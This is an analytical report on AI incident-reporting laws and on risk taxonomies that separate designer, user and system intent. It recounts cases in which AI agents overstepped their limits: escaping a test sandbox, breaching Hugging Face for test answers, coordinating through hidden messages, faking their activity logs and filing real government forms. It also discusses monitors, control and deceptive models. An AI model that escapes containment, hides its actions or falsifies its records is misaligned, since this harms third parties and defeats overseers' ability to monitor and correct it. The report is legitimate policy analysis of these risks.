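| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results | Yes | 15 days* |
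| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes | 15 days* |
| SB 53 | A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury | Yes | 15 days* |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | No | 15 days* |

*24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

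A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft unless it leads to death or injury.

The EU gives a company longer to report a death than a major power cut, so its deadlines don't simply follow severity. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

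California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The five-level scale from the 2025 Delphi study would rate 51 deaths as "substantial" but a $1 billion loss as "severe", so the law also has difficulty matching lives with money.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version instead adopts California's definition, which Illinois's SB 315 also uses. Under that definition, a developer's loss of control of a model is reportable if it injures even one person, and deception can be reportable without any injury.

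A harm threshold leaves out mistakes that are caught before they hurt anyone. In the clinic's overdose case, two nights in hospital might count as serious harm to health under the EU definition, although the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. If the pharmacist had looked at the doctor's note and corrected the dose, the model would still have made the same mistake, but there would have been no harm and nothing to report.

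### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. The agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. The researchers turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and 700 joined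 the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The breach imposed costs on a company that had nothing to do with the test, but the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt. That ruled out three of SB 53's four triggers. Arnold and Llerena therefore tested the breach against each part of the fourth:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but they might simply have tried every available way of completing the task. In July, the public did not know whether they had also tried to hide what they did.
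- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** This was arguably true. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment, and apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **A materially higher risk of catastrophe.** This was the hardest part to satisfy, because a break-in with little financial damage is a long way from mass injury.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an investigation of the breach. They found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This considerably strengthens the case for deception, though it doesn't settle whether the breach showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The finding also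 illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, which is that a company may have to investigate an event before it can tell whether the event is reportable, even though reports are meant to prompt such investigations.

OpenAI allowed this investigation voluntarily and set its limits. The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had handled the problem.

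OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) points out that even after a notification, the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

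OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Yet state officials had said that OpenAI did not need to report the breach.

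### The visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed a case that did even less damage. During a test, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that the model had not compromised the department's systems.

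SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody was physically harmed and the model seems to have been trying to finish its task, not to deceive Anthropic. Anthropic still told the State Department on 8 October and published an account the next day. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the visa forms with other cases in which its models submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In other cases, models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

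In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed only in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. A reporting deadline that started when Anthropic discovered the tip would have made little difference, since most of the delay came before then. A duty to monitor models during tests might have helped more.

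### What near misses show about causes

The Hugging Face breach did damage, so it was not a near miss, but the damage was not the type or amount that California's law requires. The visa applications were closer to a near miss. A harm threshold excludes both incidents, along with whatever investigators could learn from them.

Suppose the clinic's system misplaces a decimal point 200 times in a year, and pharmacists catch 199 of the errors. A rule that covers only injuries would produce one report, probably about the pharmacist who missed the error. The other 199 cases could show which doctors' handwriting the model misreads, which drugs it gets wrong most often, and what pharmacists checked to catch the errors.

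Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. A single case might have looked like a model behaving strangely, but together they point to a fault in how the partner set up its tests, which is probably much easier to correct than a model's general behaviour.

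Anthropic had to search for these cases. It found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of models' activity, and it didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. A rule that required companies to report such cases, without requiring them to look, might therefore have produced no reports.

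Near misses can also show which safeguards work. Hoefer suggests that a large collection of reports could show which failures recur, which controls stop them, and which kinds of alarming behaviour rarely lead to harm. A regulator that sees only disasters cannot tell how often the same behaviour ends harmlessly. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

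However, reports of near misses may be less reliable than records of injuries. An injured person can usually complain, but a near miss may leave only a log, and OpenAI's agents had altered their logs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators and that no reliable method yet exists to minimise this. Automated monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

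### The case for thresholds

Reporting is expensive, especially when a mistake can lead to a fine. The European Commission's draft reporting template is extensive and the deadlines are short, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large developer can employ a team for this, but a small company might spend time on the form that it needs to fix the fault.

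Regulators also have limited time. California's Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 by saying legislators did not intend it to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. If officials received thousands of reports about trivial errors, they could miss the important ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where staff have to check so many automated alerts that more sensitive monitors can become a burden.

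There is also a political argument for a narrow law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks and leaving room to experiment. SB 53 was a compromise after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes that bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

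Thresholds can make a company's duties more certain, depending on how legislators write them. Deaths are easy to count, but it is much harder to decide whether a model "deceived" its developer or whether property damage was "serious". California's harm triggers are therefore fairly clear but apply only after someone is hurt. The state's deception trigger can apply earlier, but companies can't easily tell when it does. A more precise rule might list events, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or someone stealing a model's weights, and require companies to report them even if no harm follows.

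How strong the overload argument is depends on how far a legislature lowers the threshold. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four break-ins of that severity, so a rule limited to similar events would hardly have overwhelmed a state office. But a duty to report every unintended action would also cover cases like those in the October disclosures where models used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Officials might reasonably not want a separate report each time this happens.

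Legislators could also make reporting less burdensome. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice first and a fuller account later, or combine less urgent events in periodic reports, with names removed. They would keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They also argue that governments would learn little from a law limited to mass casualties, because everyone would already know about such events.

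Another option is to use different channels for different events. CSET has proposed mandatory reporting for a defined set of incidents, voluntary reporting for the rest, and a way for the public to report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) draw on nine cases from safety-critical industries to consider how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. Voluntary channels are less of a burden on companies, but a company may leave out the near misses that would embarrass it most.

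These laws have thresholds besides severity. The RAISE Act covers models that took large amounts of money and computing power to train, and Matias and Zhang object that this misses risks from smaller models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Even if such a worm did enormous damage, that alone would not bring the models behind it under the Act.

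### Severity thresholds inside companies

AI companies also use severity to decide which risks to prepare for. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a type of capability only if it meets five tests. The capability must have a plausible way to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

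The severity test is much stricter than California's threshold, but OpenAI applies it to harm that a capability could cause in future, so nobody has to be hurt first. The other tests can exclude very severe risks, such as a danger that OpenAI considers catastrophic but has no good way to measure. The framework puts several less developed concerns, including models that undermine safeguards, in a separate group for further research. The agents that left the sandbox and faked their logs did something close to undermining safeguards, although their hacking skill belonged to a tracked category.

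These tests are for choosing which risks to study, not which events to report. Companies have separate plans for incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, reports that OpenAI has formal response plans with thresholds for escalating a problem internally. It found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

### Proposals and federal steps since September 2026

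GovAI, a think tank, published seven recommendations on 18 September. It wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases, including near misses, would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to identify which agent did what. They would also have to plan how to fix failures and share the lessons with the rest of the industry, and someone would check that they made the fixes.

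GovAI also recommends trying out "safe harbours", which would give companies some protection if they report early and candidly. Hoefer explains that companies might want this because a good report describes what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguards failed, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against the company. But a safe harbour could also protect a careless developer from claims by people it has harmed, so its terms would need to protect honest reporting without granting immunity for the failure itself.

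The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures on 9 October. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI, said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, calling this "not optional". The statement set no severity threshold, but it also did not define an incident or specify a penalty. A few days later, the task force put a Pentagon undersecretary in charge of designing a reporting process.

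The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA soon published a more precise definition. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It does not require harm to outsiders. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify, and the visa applications probably would too. A hack in which a criminal tricks an agent into misbehaving would not, because the agent would be following someone's instructions. "Significant" still leaves room for judgement, but it applies to what the agent did, not to how much damage followed.

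The guidance also covers control near misses, which are events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Its ten practices include keeping evidence, checking that containment works before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. The guidance gives companies a fairly clear definition, which the White House demand lacks, but all ten practices are voluntary.

Congress could make reporting compulsory. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that combines incident reporting and independent audits with limits on some state laws. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on 2 November about a workshop held in May with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers.

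## Whose intent does a taxonomy record, and what does that tell anyone to do?

The US agencies' definition of a control incident depends partly on intent, because an event qualifies only if nobody instructed the agent to do what it did. But an AI failure can involve at least three intents: the designer's, the user's and, arguably, the AI system's own.

Suppose a company makes voice-cloning software for dubbing films, and a fraudster uses it to imitate a man's daughter and ask him for money. The company wanted to sell software to studios, the fraudster wanted to steal, and the software only copied a voice. When an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a real government website, neither Anthropic nor its testers wanted this, but the model was apparently trying to finish its task.

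Intent also comes in degrees. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river may know the waste will kill the fish without wanting it to. Some taxonomies count this as intentional because the owner expected the harm, while others separate it from poisoning the fish on purpose.

### Yampolskiy's grid

These are some of Yampolskiy's examples for the eight cells of his grid:

| How it became dangerous | Before deployment | After deployment |
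|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a cyberweapon, or an employee sabotages a system | A user orders a crime, or a hacker changes the system's goal |
| By mistake | A designer gives the system a goal that conflicts with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | Scientists obtain an unfriendly AI from a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory |
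| Independently | A system that improves itself starts to pursue its own goals | A system pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

The "on purpose" row combines the intents of designers, saboteurs, users and hackers. The columns separate these people only partly, since a hacker can alter a system before or after its release. In one example, a designer builds a system to cure cancer, and a hacker reverses a single sign in its goal so that it tries to cause as many cases as possible.

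The "by mistake" row includes systems that do what their designers wanted. One example is an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce its laws. People in the West might consider the AI malevolent, but its designers made no mistake by their own standards, so the label reflects an outsider's opinion of their goal.

The "independently" row comes closest to recording the system's own intent, but it mixes deception with much milder problems. It includes both an AI that passes every safety test while waiting to take over and IBM's Watson, which picked up swearing from bad data. Cleaner data would probably have fixed Watson, but might do nothing about an AI that hides its aims. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most problems could go in several cells, and he put each one where he thought it was most likely to occur.

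### How MIT defines "intentional"

When Slattery and colleagues adapted the grid for the MIT AI Risk Repository, they first split its causes by whether they were inside or outside the AI system and whether they were intentional. They treated the whole "independently" row as unintentional, which would have included the AI that pretends to be harmless.

When the coders tried out the taxonomy, they found "cause" too broad and replaced it with "actor". An outside expert then objected that "actor" confuses AI agents with AI tools, since a gun is not an actor when someone uses it to kill. The team settled on "entity". Two coders also found the definitions of intent too vague, so the team rewrote them.

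The final definition, "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", requires no malice, so it covers the factory owner's pollution and a company's decision to release a chatbot it expects some users to become dependent on. The goal can also be an AI system's. In the March 2025 version of the repository, about 5% of the risks that the team coded by cause involved an AI system acting intentionally after deployment.

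However, each risk gets only one entity and one intent. The voice-cloning fraud would probably be coded as human and intentional, which wouldn't show that the designer and the fraudster wanted different things. If a source blamed both a careless designer and a malicious user, the coder would have to choose "other" for intent and would lose the difference between the two.

The labels also depend on how the original authors worded a risk. In Slattery and colleagues' example, many authors ultimately blame developers for bias, but coders might still have attributed the risk to AI if those authors wrote "the model generates". A database could avoid some of these problems by recording the designer's, user's and system's intent in separate columns, each with an "unknown" option.

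### Accountability in TASRA

After separating out harms with no unified group behind them, Critch and Russell sort the rest by what the technology's creators expected and wanted:

| Type of harm | What the creators expected or wanted |
|---|---|
| Bigger than expected | No major effect on society |
| Worse than expected | A major effect, but no substantial risk to society |
| Willful indifference | A substantial risk, which they accepted for profit or influence |
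| Criminal weaponization | Harm, for their own purposes |
| State weaponization | Harm, on behalf of a government |

Unlike MIT's definition, this separates the factory owner, who would come under willful indifference, from someone who wants to kill the fish. A large enough fine could persuade an owner who only wants profit to stop dumping waste, but it is less likely to stop a terrorist who wants to cause the damage.

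TASRA's questions are about the creators, though, with no separate question about users. Critch and Russell give the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype as an example of a harm that is "bigger than expected". If a criminal repurposed it, the category would describe the researchers' surprise, not the criminal's plan. The tree also has no question about the AI system's own goals.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

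By 2019, researchers commonly divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objected that both categories tend to focus on the last step before the harm. Someone who sees an accident will look for a more careful engineer, and someone who sees misuse will try to change a malicious person's motives or access. Both responses assume that changing one person's behaviour would make the harm much less likely.

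Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted analysts to consider structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape people's decisions. Technology can change these even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. For example, some historians think railways helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. AI might have a similar effect if it made missiles and submarines easier to track. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike would be under pressure to attack early in a crisis, even if its intentions were defensive.

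An apparent accident can also have structural causes. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

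"Accident" may not be the right word for a risk that engineers knowingly accepted. In a discussion of David Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a commenter took him to mean that negligence could well cause an existential catastrophe, and put such cases between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" can still imply blame. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 Max crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

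Calling the Uber crash structural could therefore shift attention from the people who switched off the brake to the company's incentives, although the crash can have both structural and individual causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, notes that structural risks can overlap with accidents and misuse, and that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. This makes structure easier to record as a separate facet than as a third category alongside accidents and misuse.

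### How later taxonomies responded

Dafoe later worked on a Google DeepMind paper that does give structure its own box. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the risks into four areas:

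- misuse, in which a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent
- misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent
- mistakes, in which the AI causes harm without knowing that it will
- structural risks, in which changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm

They chose these areas to group risks that need similar remedies, and they say the areas can overlap and don't cover everything. One gap is an AI that works exactly as a malicious developer planned. It counts as neither misuse nor misalignment, because their definitions of both apply only when the developer doesn't want the harm. Yampolskiy considered this case the most dangerous.

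Shah and colleagues also leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plan. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily create. That is a reasonable division of labour for an AI company, but it shows that naming structural risks does not ensure that anyone works on them.

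*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Only malicious use is defined by someone's intent to do harm. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malfunctions as systems failing or operating outside their intended parameters. Bengio and colleagues put unreliability and loss of control in this category, so a chatbot that gets a date wrong is grouped with an AI that evades its operators. Shah and colleagues would probably call the first a mistake and the second misalignment. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy, which can occur without malice or malfunction.

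| Scheme | Designer's intent | User's intent | AI system's intent | Harm without one responsible actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Yes, but mixed with saboteurs' | Yes, but mixed with hackers' | Partly, under "independently" | No separate category |
| Slattery and colleagues | Only if the risk is attributed to the designer | Only if the risk is attributed to the user | Only if the risk is attributed to AI | Sometimes, under "other" |
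| Critch and Russell | Yes, in most detail | No separate question | No | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | Assumed not to be harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues | No separate category | Yes | No separate category | Yes |

### Why intent matters for prevention

People who want to do harm react to defences, so a defence can protect much better against accidents than against them. Suppose a chatbot's filter has a 99% chance of blocking each dangerous request, independent of earlier attempts. Someone who makes such a request once, by accident, has a 1% chance of getting an answer, while someone who deliberately tries 500 different wordings has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

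The two kinds of risk therefore need different tests. An engineer can estimate how often the clinic's system misreads prescriptions by trying it on a large, representative sample of doctors' notes, but this would reveal little about what a determined forger could do. Shah and colleagues recommend giving extra advantages to the "red team" that attacks the system to test it, because real attackers may put in much more effort than the team does. The team might know exactly how the defences work, for example, or face weaker ones. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping the team separate from the people who built the defences, so that both groups don't overlook the same weakness.

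Privacy is another example. Samsung employees accidentally leaked confidential information to OpenAI when they used ChatGPT for help with coding. Slattery and colleagues contrast this case with deliberate attempts to extract private data from a model. Clear rules and an approved coding tool might have prevented the leak. An attacker would ignore the rules, but fear of prosecution might deter them.

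A taxonomy that records only the type of harm would group both privacy cases together, while one that also records intent would separate them. The main practical advantage of recording intent is that it indicates whether to expect the cause of a failure to adapt to a remedy, and whether a threat of punishment could deter anyone.

### Safeguards that cover several intents

Intent doesn't always determine which safeguard to use. The pharmacy's 1 mg dose limit, for instance, works against forgeries as well as misreadings. But a forger who learned about the limit could write five 1 mg prescriptions, while the model's misreadings would not change to get around it. The clinic should install the limit in either case. Intent matters more for deciding how often to check that the limit still works.

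Several safeguards in Shah and colleagues' plan work against both misuse and misalignment. A company can limit misuse by restricting a powerful model to approved users and monitoring their requests. It can guard against misalignment by treating the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. In one of the plan's scenarios, a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, and good security could stop them both. A funder who compared projects one category at a time might count only part of a safeguard's benefit.

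Monitoring is another reason it can be useful to treat some AI systems as adversaries. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train a model, the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. This can happen even if the model doesn't resent being watched, because training can reward whatever behaviour the monitor misses.

Sometimes a remedy for one harmful intent makes another more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what people want could be very useful to someone planning mass murder. They think alignment need not involve this trade-off, and they recommend robustness, methods for controlling AI systems, and especially good governance. Recording users' intent and systems' intent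 separately would at least make it easier to notice when progress on one is causing problems with the other.

### Harms that nobody intended

Critch and Russell imagine an algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers start using it to reject job applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, so more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police also use the algorithm, which directs them towards unemployed people, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look even more accurate.

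No employer wants to raise the crime rate, and a single employer that stopped using the algorithm would make little difference. Courts and regulators in the story try to ban the algorithm but struggle to build a case, because it uses publicly available information. Deterrence can't do much when nobody is clearly breaking a rule. An intent column would probably record the harm as unintentional, like the clinic's misreading, even though an engineer could fix the misreading but not the labour market.

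Critch and Russell suggest new norms for everyone involved, comparing them to food regulation. A little lead in one meal is imperceptible, but lead in many meals can gradually damage people's mental health. The US therefore classifies and tests food and makes shops keep records, whether or not anybody meant to poison their customers. When nobody intends harm, punishment is a poor place to start, but it can still play a part once such rules exist, because a company that knowingly breaks them can be fined.

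### Can an AI system intend anything?

Whose intent a taxonomy records depends on what "intend" means. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer has at most "derived" intentionality, which is to say that its states are about something only because people gave them that meaning. Someone who accepts this can still say that a system "intends" a result, in the practical sense that it keeps moving towards that result and changes its behaviour when something gets in the way.

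The clinic's system illustrates the practical sense of intent. If the pharmacy's software rejected its 5 mg prescription and the system did nothing more, we would have no reason to think it had been trying to do anything except read the note. If it instead submitted five 1 mg prescriptions, we could reasonably describe it as trying to get the dose approved. This wouldn't show that it was conscious or wanted to hurt the patient.

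Taxonomies that use mental terms such as "knowing" need to define them carefully. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of misalignment relies on a "very expansive" notion of knowing. The definition covers a bias that a model learned as a kind of instinct, and cases where training taught a model to believe sincerely that a harmful action was good. Many people would call these mistakes, so two annotators could agree completely about what a system did and still label it differently.

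### Objective standards for AI

Courts face this problem when liability depends on a state of mind. In the US, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes, there may be no human speaker who knew about it, and it makes little sense to ask what the chatbot knew.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways around this, both of which the law already uses. Courts can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, whatever is going on inside it, or they can ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program took reasonable care. Either way, the law holds people and companies responsible rather than the software.

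Ayres and Balkin would therefore treat the chatbot like a defective product, not like a reckless journalist. A court would consider whether its designers chose training data carefully, tested the model, filtered out harmful statements and responded to new problems. Users can also be liable. Ayres and Balkin would count it as malice if someone wrote a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true. Copyright law could work similarly. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for "willful" infringement, but since a language model can't infringe willfully, they would ask whether the people behind it acted reasonably.

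This makes it easier to hold people liable for an AI's words than for their own, and Ayres and Balkin defend the difference. The law sometimes requires proof of a person's state of mind because people who fear punishment for an honest mistake may stop saying things that are true or useful. Today's AI programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear. A company might still make its chatbot refuse to discuss public figures, but a duty of reasonable care should create less pressure to do this than automatic liability for every error would.

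The proposal also needs someone to hold responsible. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents may sometimes have no identifiable human in that role. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider how to design agents that obey human laws themselves. This could help when no responsible person can be found, but somebody would still have to build the agents that way.

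Ayres and Balkin's approach suggests that a taxonomy should record what designers and users could have foreseen and what precautions they took. In the clinic's case, that would include whether anyone had tested the system on decimal points. These facts are easier to check than a machine's state of mind, and they show whose behaviour should change, but they are less useful for predicting what the system will do next.

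### The case for recording apparent goals

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think it is a mistake to dismiss AI intent because machines lack minds, as they say Ayres and Balkin do. They argue that intent in law has never simply described a person's mental state, since courts infer it from behaviour and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Gervais and Nay also oppose making AI systems legal persons and want humans to remain responsible. They add that a system's apparent goals can be useful evidence.

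One reason to attribute intent to a system that adapts to its circumstances is that a mechanical description of it quickly becomes impractical, and it is easier to predict what it will do from what it seems to be trying to achieve. Gervais and Nay would have courts consider how independently a system acts, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it is used. A system might meet the standard for one legal purpose but not another, so its behaviour could count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

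They also tested persistence in 50 trials in which AI agents faced one failure after another. They found no agent that drifted from its assigned goal, although some stopped trying to achieve it. Under severe constraints, agents switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, though their instructions suggested neither. This is good evidence that agents can look for new ways to reach a goal, but weaker evidence about harmful behaviour, because people had given them their goals.

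In the law on dangerous animals, a record of behaviour can matter without any theory of the animal's mind. An owner who knows that a dog is dangerous can be liable for its bite even if the owner was not careless, and no court has to decide whether the dog meant it. Gervais and Nay point out that people engineer AI, unlike animals, so investigators can also trace its behaviour to design decisions.

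Apparent goals could help investigators connect failures that look unrelated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were after the answers to a test, and the model that filed visa applications was trying to complete a form. The harm was very different, and the developer didn't want it in either case. But both systems seem to have pursued an assigned task in a way nobody had approved. After the Hugging Face breach, an engineer who looked only at the software flaw might fix it and stop there, while one who also considered the apparent goal would check for other ways to reach the answers.

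Annotators may see goals where there are none. Gervais and Nay note that people readily attribute purpose to anything that converses coherently, and a news report may encourage this by describing a simple error as a rebellion. Annotators could reduce the problem by keeping their interpretation separate from the evidence: what the system was told to do, what blocked it, what it tried next and whether it concealed anything. For example, another investigator can check "Submitted the real form after the practice copy failed to load" against the logs, even if they disagree about whether the model intended it.

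## Where do categories that mix intent with outcome mislead?

Careful notes about intent are of little use if a taxonomy has no separate place for them. Many taxonomies use a single list in which some categories, such as "malicious use," describe what somebody wanted and others, such as "privacy loss," describe what happened. If a stalker uses an AI tool to work out a woman's address from her holiday photos, the case fits both categories, and the annotator has to choose if the rules allow only one.

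That choice changes the totals. If a database holds 60 accidental privacy losses and 40 cases like the stalker's, its total for privacy loss could be anything from 60 to 100, depending on the annotators' habits. Any ranking based on the totals would depend on those habits too.

Overlapping categories are less of a problem when they are all kinds of harm than when some describe intent and others describe outcomes. If a car crash causes both an injury and a financial loss, an annotator who has to pick one can ask which was worse. The annotator can't ask that about a stalker's malice and the victim's loss of privacy, because intent and harm can't be measured on the same scale.

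A category can safely combine intent and outcome if the list also includes the same outcome with the opposite intent. When the list has both "deliberate privacy loss" and "accidental privacy loss", the annotator records both the intent and the outcome, and anyone who wants the total for privacy loss can add the two counts.

### False information and disinformation

The *AI Risk Repository*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, separates falsehoods by intent in its domain list. The domain "False or misleading information" covers AI systems that "inadvertently" generate or spread it. Disinformation campaigns, which people run "with the aim to manipulate" politics or opinion, come under a different domain, malicious actors. Two identical articles wrongly announcing that a polling station had closed could keep the same number of voters at home, but they would belong in different domains if one was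 a chatbot's error and the other was meant to deceive.

When a category mixes intent with outcome, an annotator has to judge intent before recording the harm, even though the harm is often easier to establish. If a false article about an election is anonymous, it may be obvious that voters believed it but impossible to tell whether its author did. Intent can also change as a claim spreads, for instance if a chatbot states something false by mistake and a campaigner who knows it is false repeats it.

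The list has other similar overlaps. An AI system that infers private facts about people without their consent belongs under privacy, but "malicious surveillance" belongs under malicious actors. Child sexual abuse material is an example of toxic content, while "humiliating or sexual imagery" appears under fraud and manipulation.

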